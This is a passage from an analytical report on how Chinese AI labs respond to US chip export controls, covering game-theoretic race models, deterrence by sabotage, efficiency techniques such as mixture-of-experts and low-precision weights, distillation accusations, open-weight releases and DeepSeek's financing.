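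Liang was asking investors to trust his team with their money, and his certainty about AGI and his claim that the talent gap comes down to compute both helped his pitch. Other remarks hurt it. He said that their money would not let DeepSeek compete at the largest scale, and that China might have no broad structural advantage. According to ChinaTalk, he also said that DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than its rivals did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips". This was his most damaging remark, since it could bring legal trouble for his suppliers and closer attention from Washington, and he had no reason to invent it.

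Lau and Wu gave their shareholders bad news, which executives usually have reason to avoid. But executives also like to lower expectations early, and Wu could use the shortage to justify spending on Alibaba's own chips. Still, both described specific problems at companies they run, and investors will be able to check within a year or two whether Hunyuan's updates came late and whether Alibaba's shortage grew.

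## What a trailing competitor gains by racing, following or agreeing to limits

A competitor that expects to lose can still try to win, let others go first and copy them, or seek an agreement that limits everyone. Its best choice depends on how likely it is to win, how bad losing would be, and how much danger racing adds. Theorists have built simple mathematical models of this choice. They cannot forecast what Chinese labs will do, but they help identify which facts matter.

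### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a weaker team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

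Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the second team gets s(1 − e). Staying behind is at least as good when:

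s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ ÷ e, the highest level that doesn't tempt the second team to overtake. If its lead is larger than e, it can afford complete safety. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5. The second team then gets 0.2 whether it stays behind (0.5 × 0.4) or overtakes (0.5 − 0.3). The chance of disaster is 1 − Δ ÷ e:

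| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity 0.3 | Enmity 0.6 | Enmity 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 67% | 83% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

The second team never wins in this version of the model, but the threat of being overtaken determines how much risk the leader takes. Export controls that lengthen the American lead should therefore make American labs more careful if enmity stays the same. If the controls also increase enmity, American labs may take more risk instead. For example, if the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 63%.

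A leader also might not use its advantage to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time for safety work at the critical moment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

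The danger also depends on how much a team can gain by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team could gain by cutting corners. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% if µ is 1 and 42% if µ is 2. With five teams and a µ of 1, it is 83%.

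A shortage of chips probably makes µ larger, because a lab can't get more chips by skipping safety tests. Skipping tests can save some time, but Chinese labs may have little left to save. Z.ai, for instance, already releases its models within days of finishing them.

Armstrong and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both capabilities are public, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to take more risks.

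*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager 2024) describes how knowing who is ahead, and by how much, can also reduce the danger. A side that overestimates its rival may put too much effort into capability and too little into safety, while a side that learns it is far behind may give up the race. Public tests such as CAISI's could therefore make a Chinese lab less reckless if it is far behind, but more reckless if it is close to the leader.

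### When a laggard takes the gamble

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose once and can't delay. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), two states repeatedly decide whether to deploy a risky technology, deploy a weaker but safer version, or wait until they understand the technology better. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers it by e, which is always less than 1. Knowledge grows by chance over time, so the laggard may catch up if it waits.

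A laggard that is very far behind tends to wait, because it would probably lose even if it took risks. A laggard that is moderately behind and strongly fears losing is more dangerous, because it has a real chance of winning, but only if it deploys before it knows how to do so safely. The leader may then deploy early as well, to end the contest before the laggard causes a disaster. In this situation the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, as the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* also notes. The laggard can then get the same performance more safely.

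Under certain conditions, Stafford and colleagues give an exact test for when the race is harmless. They multiply enmity, which is how bad losing is relative to a disaster, by the chance that the laggard's weaker technology would end the contest in a given period, through either victory or disaster. If the product is no more than twice the risk of the cautious version, neither side deploys until it has mastered the technology. For example, if the cautious version carries a 1% risk and the weaker technology has a 12% chance of ending the contest, both sides wait as long as losing is at most a sixth as bad as a disaster.

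Safer technology can also make the race more dangerous. In one numerical example, with an enmity of 0.3, both sides deploy at full power if the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17%. If the risk is slightly higher, the laggard waits. Research that lowers the risk from 18% to 16% could therefore lead to more disasters, because the laggard would then deploy too.

By these standards, Chinese labs' lag of four to eight months might be short enough that a government that feared an American victory would think a gamble worthwhile. A much longer lag would make the gamble pointless. But the draft treats knowledge as the limiting factor and leaves out chips. A Chinese lab that knows how to build a system but can't run it at scale has less to gain from deploying early.

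### A worked example

A trailing country can race, follow or agree to limits. All the numbers here are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter. Winning is worth 100 to the country, a rival's victory 30, an agreement that both sides keep 50, and an agreement that the rival breaks 10. A catastrophe subtracts 100.

If the country races, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. If it follows, the chance is 5%, and it still has a 5% chance of winning because the leader might stumble. A kept agreement carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. Suppose that a country that races has a 20% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe:

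Racing: 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30) ≈ 15

Following: 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × (0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 30) ≈ 27

Kept agreement: 0.02 × (−100) + 0.98 × 50 = 47

Racing is the worst choice because it adds a lot of danger for only a 20% chance of winning. It beats following only if that chance exceeds about 41%. Lin Junyang also gave an estimate of 20% at AGI-Next, but he was not forecasting AGI.

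Whether the country should agree to limits depends on how much it trusts its rival to keep them. If q is the chance that the rival does, agreeing is worth 47q + 10(1 − q). Agreeing is better than following when q exceeds about 45%.

If the leader has the same payoffs as the laggard, and the laggard merely follows, the leader wins in 95% of the cases without a catastrophe, so its position is worth about 87. It would accept the agreement, worth 47, only if it thought the chance of catastrophe without one was above about 25%. A laggard that has visibly stopped racing therefore gives the leader less reason to agree to limits, or to keep them.

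*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the trailing competitor agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each side loses the benefit if it cheats. When the rewards for being ahead are high, however, the pact works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

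### If the winner takes everything, or others can copy the lead

In the example, a rival's victory is disappointing but bearable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters expect losing to be much worse. They think that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, the leader will keep extending its advantage until it can disarm everyone else with little loss to itself. Supporters of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without giving any country such power.

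The payoffs in the table vary to fit each view. In all three rows, a broken agreement is worth 20 less than a rival's victory, and a trailing competitor that races has a 20% chance of winning. The last column shows how much trust the trailing competitor needs for agreeing to limits to be worth more than either racing or following.

| Situation | Racing | Following | Kept agreement | Trust needed |
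| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 15 | 27 | 47 | 45% |
| Winner takes everything (rival's victory worth −50) | −36 | −45 | 47 | 29% |
| Others can copy the lead (winning worth 60, rival's victory 50) | 22 | 43 | 47 | 76% |

If the first country to reach AGI gets all the benefits, a trailing country prefers racing to following, even if it will probably lose. An agreement to limits also becomes more attractive, but it is harder to trust because the leader has more to gain by cheating. If others can copy the leader's advances, racing is never worthwhile, however good the trailing country's chances of winning. Following is then almost as good as an agreement that both sides keep, so the trailing country has little reason to risk its rival cheating.

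*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that AI advantages don't last, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Even the average seven-month lag Epoch AI measured is short for most economic purposes.

Supporters of the dominance doctrine would answer that seven months is enough if AI research is automated. Past lags can't settle this, because people did most of the research at the time. Liang Wenfeng expects progress to have no critical point, which is a reason to follow. Someone who expects a sudden acceleration has more reason to race or to seek an agreement.

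The case for racing often takes the form of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this with an example in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore races, and both end up with 2 instead of 3.

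Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this dilemma as a model of AI development. They argue that racing adds so much danger that it can hurt even the likely winner, and they doubt that building AGI first would give a country complete control over the others. The dilemma also treats the two sides as equals, so it overstates what a side that is short of compute and likely to lose would gain from racing.

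### Sabotage as a fourth option

A trailing competitor might also stop the leader from reaching AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each major power would threaten to disable any AI project that seemed about to give a rival overwhelming power. The threat would discourage all of them from starting such a project.

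The name recalls nuclear deterrence, but under MAIM a state would strike before its rival succeeded, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest fully automated AI research as a possible trigger. States would start with milder interference and escalate if the rival carried on. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is feasible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, and most labs have weak security.

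Sabotage could appeal to a country short of chips, since disabling a data centre takes far less compute than matching it. Suppose that sabotage works half the time, and that success leaves neither side dominant, an outcome worth 40. If it fails, the result is as bad as a broken agreement. There is also a 15% chance of war, which counts as a catastrophe. In the original example, sabotage is then worth about 6, much less than following. If the winner takes everything, it is worth about −28, which is better than either racing or following. Sabotage is therefore attractive only to a laggard that finds losing intolerable.

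Critics doubt that the threat would work. According to Hendrycks and Khoja's summary of their objections, David Abecassis argues that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, point out that a state that gives in loses its AI programme anyway, so it may as well risk being attacked. Poor intelligence could also lead a state to strike too early.

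Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that a rival would have to spend heavily to protect its data centres even if nobody attacked them. They also argue that the danger comes from pursuing superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. In their view, the threat of sabotage could eventually give states a reason to accept inspections and enforceable limits, which would increase the trust an agreement needs.

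Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful that states would act. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States risking nuclear war over data centres that look harmless. They think this could change if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. But if officials can't recognise that this is happening, the threat is weak when it would be most useful.

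### Whether China is in a race at all

In all of these models, each competitor is a single player that cares who finishes first, but China has several players that want different things. Beijing blocked Chinese companies from buying H200 chips that they wanted. DeepSeek's founder is certain that his company will build AGI, and Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the established companies that now explicitly aim for superintelligence. The American side is also divided, since Nvidia profits from selling the chips that other Americans want to withhold.

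There is also a dispute about whether China is trying to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues say that, at least in public, China is not obviously talking or acting as if it is. They add that neither China nor the US has adopted the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government sees them as essential to national security.

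Rendall and colleagues argue that Washington isn't consistently racing either, because it repeatedly loosened its chip controls and approved H200 sales. They wrote before the November rule, which weakens this part of their argument. Their case about China rests largely on others' research and on public behaviour, which might not reveal a secret programme. But Beijing's refusal of the H200 is hard to explain if its top priority is reaching AGI quickly.

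Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a country as racing only if reaching AGI before others is the main aim of its AI policy. A country that mainly wants useful AI throughout its economy is not racing, however much it spends. In 2025 they thought no race to AGI had begun.

The models can account for much of this objection. If Beijing doesn't regard an American AGI as a disaster, its enmity is low and a rival's victory is still worth a lot to it, so the models predict that it will follow. One can also apply them to each lab separately, with the government as another player that controls part of the chip supply. This is more realistic but gives less definite answers, because a lab may care more about its domestic rivals than about OpenAI.

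The other reply is that a race can start because people believe one is happening. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans insist that it already is, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that each country can influence whether the other races. Whether China is racing today therefore matters less for prediction than how its government would react to signs that the United States was about to win.

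### What each response would look like

A shortage of compute makes racing hard to recognise, because a lab that would like to race may have to behave like a follower. DeepSeek trains fairly small models, but Liang told investors that larger ones were out of reach for now. How a lab uses additional chips is better evidence of whether it is racing. A racing lab would put most of them into its next flagship model and accept slower service or lower revenue in the meantime. It might also shorten its safety tests or release a model despite known faults.

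A racing government would take every good foreign chip it could get and combine the compute now scattered among many developers into one large project. It would probably also restrict what its researchers publish. If Beijing suddenly let companies buy H200s and directed all the chips to one lab, that would be strong evidence that it had started racing.

Followers should adopt new methods after a fairly steady delay, some months after American labs have shown that they work. They would spend more of their money on lower prices, efficient models and serving users than on untested ideas. Quick releases are weak evidence of whether a lab is racing or following, since it might hurry either to overtake the leader or to keep up with other followers.

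Interest in an agreement is the easiest response to fake, because speeches and declarations require almost no sacrifice. Better evidence would be a lab that holds back a finished model, or a government that lets foreign inspectors into a data centre or tells its rival about a dangerous failure. If Chinese interest in limits grew whenever China fell further behind and faded whenever it narrowed the gap, falling behind would be a likely cause. The terms of a proposal are also evidence, because a laggard that still hoped to win would gladly support limits that slowed only the leader.

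## Following the leader at lower cost

A lab that follows the leader saves money mainly by avoiding failed experiments. Suppose the leader tests 20 ideas at $5 million each, finds one that works, and spends $100 million on the final training run, for a total of $200 million. A follower that knows which idea worked might need only two tests to get the details right, so it would pay $110 million for a similar model. It would still have to spend the full $100 million on the final run unless it also found a cheaper way to train.

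A follower can benefit even when the leader keeps its method secret, because a team that knows a goal is reachable has a reason to keep going after failures that would otherwise end the project. OpenAI revealed little about how it trained o1, the reasoning model it previewed in September 2024, yet DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months later.

Yao Shunyu said at AGI-Next that Chinese teams expect to work out a proven method within a few months, according to ChinaTalk's translation. He blamed their reluctance to try unproven ones on China's economic environment and culture. A shortage of compute gives labs another reason to avoid them. If each new idea has a 5% chance of working, a lab that can afford 100 tests a year will almost certainly find at least one that does. A lab that can afford five tests has only a 23% chance:

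1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

### Getting more out of each chip

Chinese labs also try to make the final run cheaper. Most of their leading models use a mixture-of-experts design, which splits much of the network into blocks called experts. For each token, a small router picks a few experts and the others do nothing, so the compute depends on the active parameters and not on the total. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and Moonshot's report on an earlier model, *Kimi K2* (2025), give enough detail to estimate pretraining compute with the rule of thumb used earlier:

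| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

If all of V4-Pro's parameters had been active, pretraining would have taken about 33 times as much compute. That figure overstates the saving, because a model that used all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token would probably be more capable. The design doesn't save memory, since the chips still have to hold every expert.

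V4-Pro scored about as well as GPT-5 in CAISI's tests, eight months after GPT-5 came out. By these estimates, DeepSeek used about a seventh as much compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, eight months of ordinary progress would cut the compute needed roughly in half. The remaining factor of about three would come from DeepSeek's own efficiency and whatever it learned from the leaders. But the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative and the one for V4-Pro leaves out post-training, so the remaining factor could easily be two or five.

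**More efficient attention.** Attention is the part of a model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. In the standard design, the model compares each new token with all the tokens before it, so a text 100 times as long needs about 10,000 times as many comparisons. The chips also have to store data about every earlier token, in what engineers call the KV cache.

DeepSeek-V4 alternates between two ways of reducing this work. Some layers merge small groups of tokens into single entries and then use only the most relevant ones. Others merge much larger groups and use all the merged entries. Both also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, because these usually matter most. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the compute per token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needed. The smaller cache lets a chip handle more long conversations at once.

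Moonshot's method, Kimi Delta Attention, keeps a fixed-size summary of the text and corrects it as each token arrives. A fixed-size summary can lose details, so every fourth attention layer still applies full attention to the whole text. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, said at AGI-Next that an experimental version ran six to ten times as fast as full attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another developer's model, describes a test on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, in which the method raised mathematics scores by about two to six percentage points over the similar method that Alibaba used in Qwen3-Next.

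These savings are small for short questions and largest for tasks with long inputs, such as big programming projects. Those tasks also make reinforcement learning expensive.

**Lower precision.** Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory needed by three quarters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and 4-bit weights. At 16 bits, the weights would take up 5.6 terabytes and need 59 of Nvidia's H20 chips, which have 96 gigabytes of memory each. If all the weights were stored in 4 bits, they would fit on 15 chips.

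Rounding weights this heavily can make a model less accurate, so DeepSeek and Moonshot simulate the rounding during post-training to help the model adapt to it. DeepSeek acknowledges that existing chips multiply 4-bit weights no faster than 8-bit ones, so for now 4-bit weights mostly save memory. In congressional testimony, Chan (2026) said that Alibaba has pushed 4-bit versions of its Qwen models hard, but that some research has found that extremely low precision harms performance.

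**The Muon optimiser.** An optimiser determines how a model's weights change after each batch of training data. With common optimisers, a few strong patterns can dominate the change. Muon rebalances each block of changes so that weaker patterns count about as much as strong ones. Yang said this let Moonshot get the same improvement from half as many tokens.

Jordan and colleagues introduced the Muon optimizer in 2024. Moonshot found that training with Muon could become unstable, added a correction, and then trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in error. DeepSeek then used Muon for most of V4 but kept training stable in a different way. Chinese labs evidently follow both the Americans and one another.

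**Fitting software to hardware.** The experts in a large model are spread over many chips, so data has to travel to the right chip and back. DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups so that the chips can send data for the next group while they calculate with the current one. DeepSeek reports that this made ordinary serving 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast on Nvidia and Huawei chips, and some time-sensitive work almost twice as fast.

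DeepSeek also worked out how fast the links between chips need to be. For V4-Pro, each gigabyte a second of link speed supports about 6.1 trillion operations a second. A chip with the H100's 8-bit speed would therefore need:

1,979 ÷ 6.1 ≈ 320 gigabytes a second

Faster links would add little for this part of the work. That matters for Chinese hardware, where slow links have been a particular weakness.

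### What the savings add up to

The separate savings can't simply be multiplied, because they apply to different parts of the work. Moonshot says K3's new design, better training methods and better data together improved its "scaling efficiency" about 2.5 times over K2. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that scaling efficiency measures how much a model improves for a given amount of compute.

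K2 and K3 came out a year apart, so Moonshot's gain is slightly below the threefold yearly gain assumed earlier for the whole field. If American labs improve at the assumed rate, Moonshot's efficiency work keeps it from falling much further behind but does not close the gap. Outsiders can't check whether American labs are improving that fast, because the leading ones publish little about their methods.

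Moonshot also used its savings to build a larger model. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, up from 33 billion in K2, according to *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of Moonshot's technical report. Each token therefore takes about three times as much compute. Moonshot charges $3 per million new input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which also covers K3, points out that these are not discount prices, in sharp contrast to R1's.

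Following close behind the leader has become expensive, but K3 can still be cheaper for a given job. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, it cost about $2 a task, half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with similar accuracy.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation makes post-training cheaper. A developer gives a strong model many tasks, collects its answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Answers that include the reasoning are especially useful because the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the result.

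This can replace some of the work of human experts and some reinforcement learning. If a model solves a hard task only once in 50 attempts, a lab has to pay for about 50 attempts to get one success to train on. A stronger model may supply a good solution on its first try.

Labs routinely distill their own models. DeepSeek, for example, trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, then distilled them into V4. The dispute is about Chinese labs distilling American models without permission.

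In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the exchanges concerned programming and the use of software tools, although DeepSeek's focused on reasoning.

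In September Anthropic said it had disrupted further attempts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, according to VOA. OpenAI also said it had stopped an effort to extract protected reasoning from its models, and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot.

Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from its architecture, not distillation. This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's February accusation, made five months before K3 came out, but it is harder to reconcile with the later accusations. Outsiders can't settle the matter, since the American companies hold the account records and compete with the labs they accuse.

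Even if the accusations are true, distillation can't have replaced pretraining. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (an assumed figure), they would total 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. DeepSeek's alleged share would be about a hundredth of the 32 billion. But post-training uses far less data than pretraining, so several million good examples of programming work could make a real difference there. On these numbers, MiniMax and Moonshot had much more to gain than DeepSeek.

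Chan concludes that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress, and cites published research that American scientists recognise as original. The independent test of Kimi Delta Attention supports Moonshot's claim that its architecture helped, though it can't rule out that distillation helped too. A slowdown in a lab's updates would be informative if it came after American companies blocked the lab's access but before the lab lost any compute. The reported delay to GLM-5.5 doesn't meet that condition because the lab lost access and compute at about the same time.

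### Why Chinese labs give models away

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and soon had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked compute, according to genaiassembling in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. About ten days later it published the weights, which let other companies serve the model on their own chips. Most of these would be cloud companies, since Moonshot recommends running K3 on a system with at least 64 AI chips.

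A lab that would have to turn customers away for lack of compute loses less by releasing its weights and letting other companies serve those customers. Alibaba has more compute than the start-ups and keeps some of its models closed, which fits this explanation. But Moonshot promised K3's weights on launch day, so the shortage that followed did not cause their release.

Open models also have commercial advantages. Business customers are DeepSeek's largest source of revenue, according to the leaked investor minutes discussed by ChinaTalk. DeepSeek earns nothing when companies run its models on their own machines, so these customers presumably pay DeepSeek to run the models for them. In February 2025, DeepSeek put daily revenue from selling access to R1 at about $562,000, roughly six and a half times its cost.

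Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese customers pay little for text models, so labs increasingly depend on foreign users for growth. A free model is an easy way to reach them. Outside developers also improve open models at their own expense. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues found that the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the official releases in every size class, with the largest gains for small models.

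Some users were short of compute too. Lin Junyang of Alibaba said at AGI-Next that his team had built a 1.8-billion-parameter model for its own experiments because it lacked the resources to run all of them on a larger one. A junior colleague persuaded him to release it so that students without much compute could finish their degrees.

The Chinese government has its own reasons to support open models. In July 2026, Xi Jinping made openness central to China's approach to AI in his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Kristy Loke, a contributor to Graylin and colleagues' report on the conference, thinks Beijing wants to supply the world with affordable AI and benefit from foreign ideas in return.

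Beijing may nevertheless restrict foreign access to China's most capable models. Officials have been discussing limits with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu since June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce is leading the talks, and the options range from simple registration to keeping the best future models inside China. Gradient Flow reports that officials have not made a decision.

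Lab leaders at the Shanghai conference said they were under no pressure to close their models. They may not have known about the talks, officials may disagree among themselves, or the proposed limits may be narrower than a general ban. Strict limits would hurt labs that are short of chips, because foreign cloud companies could no longer serve the labs' newest models. The labs would have to serve foreign customers themselves or give them up.

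### How much the controls are responsible

Jin and colleagues looked for effects of US policy on GitHub, a website where developers share code. They counted forks, which are copies that developers make to use or change a project. Around major US policy events, weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States, a difference of about seven forks per project over a year. The difference was largest around export controls that directly limited access to advanced compute.

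After the first controls in October 2022, Chinese researchers also paid relatively more attention to compressing models and running them cheaply. Jin and colleagues treat these results as associations, not as proof that the controls caused the change. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, weeks after the first controls, which gave every developer a new reason to care about the cost of running language models. China and the United States had also adopted policies favouring open-source AI before the chip controls escalated.

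An early case study shows how much Chinese labs borrowed from companies with plenty of chips. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examined Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent said it had trained on H20s. Tencent used a mixture-of-experts design, Google Brain's 16-bit number format, and Microsoft's DeepSpeed software, which splits a model among many chips. Gupta and colleagues argued that such techniques were undermining controls based on chip performance. They also noted that American university labs use these techniques because they can't get enough good chips either.

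Rich labs have reasons to be efficient too. If a company halves the compute needed for each answer, it can serve twice as many users with the same chips. American labs and chipmakers are also working on 4-bit formats. Chan thinks efficiency is much more central to research in China, largely out of necessity, but he attributes this to a lack of capital as well as export controls. The price war among Chinese developers adds to the pressure to be efficient.

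The best evidence that the controls mattered comes from work to overcome the weaknesses of restricted chips. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had given slower links to other chips to comply with the 2022 rule. DeepSeek's method sends data between chips while they calculate, so a model can run with slower links. It also works on Huawei's chips. A lab with the best Nvidia hardware would have had less reason to develop this method, though even it builds on earlier research. The controls probably made Chinese labs work harder on efficiency and influenced which problems they chose, but the labs would have done much of this work anyway.

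### Attempts at original research

Chinese labs also produce ideas that other labs adopt. Z.ai adopted an attention method that DeepSeek invented, and the developer of AliceAI's model adopted Moonshot's. In its work on connections between layers, DeepSeek took someone else's idea and made it practical.

In an ordinary model, each layer adds its result to a single stream of data that runs through the network. Researchers had proposed using several parallel streams and mixing them at every layer, which gives the model more flexibility at little cost. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. If each mixing step made the signal just 10% stronger, 60 layers would multiply it about 300 times:

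1.1⁶⁰ ≈ 304

DeepSeek solved this by requiring that no number in the mixing table be negative and that every row and column add up to one. The mixing can then average the streams but not amplify them.

This was original work, but it improved a kind of model that already existed. Continual learning would be a bigger departure. According to ChinaTalk, Liang Wenfeng considers it essential to AGI but admits that DeepSeek doesn't yet know how to achieve it. He tries to keep required tasks to half of his researchers' time. They can spend the other half on their own ideas if compute is available, so the shortage also limits how far they can explore.

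DeepSeek's engineers hope that processing long texts efficiently will help with this problem. A model that can read a million tokens can consult a long record of its earlier work, though it doesn't learn from that record by changing its weights. Tang Jie of Z.ai also listed memory and continual learning among his goals for 2026. Yao described Chinese researchers as avoiding unproven problems, and both men are exceptions, but neither had shown that the problem could be solved.

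A Chinese lab that did solve it might not keep its lead for long. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish detailed accounts of their methods, so American labs, which have far more chips, could reproduce a published breakthrough at a larger scale.

### Where following breaks down

A follower needs to know what the leader has achieved. While an American company keeps a new model in-house, competitors can't test it or learn from its answers, and they may not know that a new method has worked. When a company releases a model but hides its reasoning, competitors see its answers but not the steps that led to them. They can still try to find a similar method themselves, as DeepSeek did with R1, but that takes more compute than copying the steps.

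Blocking distillation would slow Chinese labs' updates. The labs also face the loss of rented compute, which better algorithms can only partly offset. Moonshot's 2.5-fold efficiency gain would let it train an equally good model with 40% of the compute. If it lost the other 60%, a year of efficiency work would leave it with a model no better than its last one.

Before the November rule, Paul Triolo expected Moonshot to keep flagship pretraining on Nvidia chips if it could get them, and to move other work to Huawei's chips first, starting with serving users and fine-tuning. The new rule threatens Moonshot's flagship pretraining.

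Following the leader would be hardest if AI greatly sped up its developer's own research. AI has begun to do this on a small scale in China too. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the team's work optimising kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip.

Suppose an American lab builds a model that doubles the speed of its research, and a Chinese lab builds an equally good one eight months later. In those eight months, the American lab makes as much progress as it would previously have made in 16. Once both labs have these models, the Chinese lab is still eight months behind, but those eight months now represent twice as much progress. If each new model speeds up research again, the difference in ability keeps growing even if the delay stays the same. The delay would probably grow too, because a lab that is short of chips can't test all the extra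 ideas its model produces.

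## Resignation, patience or a different goal

A company can expect to trail its rivals for years and still try as hard as it can to catch them. A developer is fatalistic only if it believes it can't overcome the US lead and reduces its effort as a result. A fatalistic lab would probably spend less on frontier models, stop naming AGI as its aim and lose its more ambitious researchers. Each of these could also happen to a lab that had not given up, for example because it had money for chips but nobody would sell it any.

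### DeepSeek's money and priorities

DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in mid-2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan at a valuation above $50 billion. Liang Wenfeng supplied about 20 billion yuan of that. As recently as April, reports had suggested a round of at least $300 million at a $10 billion valuation, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026).

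Most of the other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. They get no votes and can't sell for five years, so they can't force DeepSeek to put profit before research. The exception is a state-backed AI fund, which invested about $150 million directly, roughly 2% of the round it had considered leading, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* adds that the fund kept its voting rights. Reuters could not verify the terms when they first appeared, but the Wall Street Journal's own sources later gave a similar account of the partnership and the lock-up.

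Liang owned nearly 90% of DeepSeek before the round, and he bought more shares in it. If he had thought the company's main aim was out of reach, this would have been a good time to sell. The purchase also protected his control, but control matters most to someone who still has plans for the company.

Liang has been unusually willing to neglect products. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek considered shutting down its consumer products in 2025, and Liang told investors that the company had deliberately left many existing products unimproved. He wanted his staff to concentrate on AGI, which he calls the "main quest".

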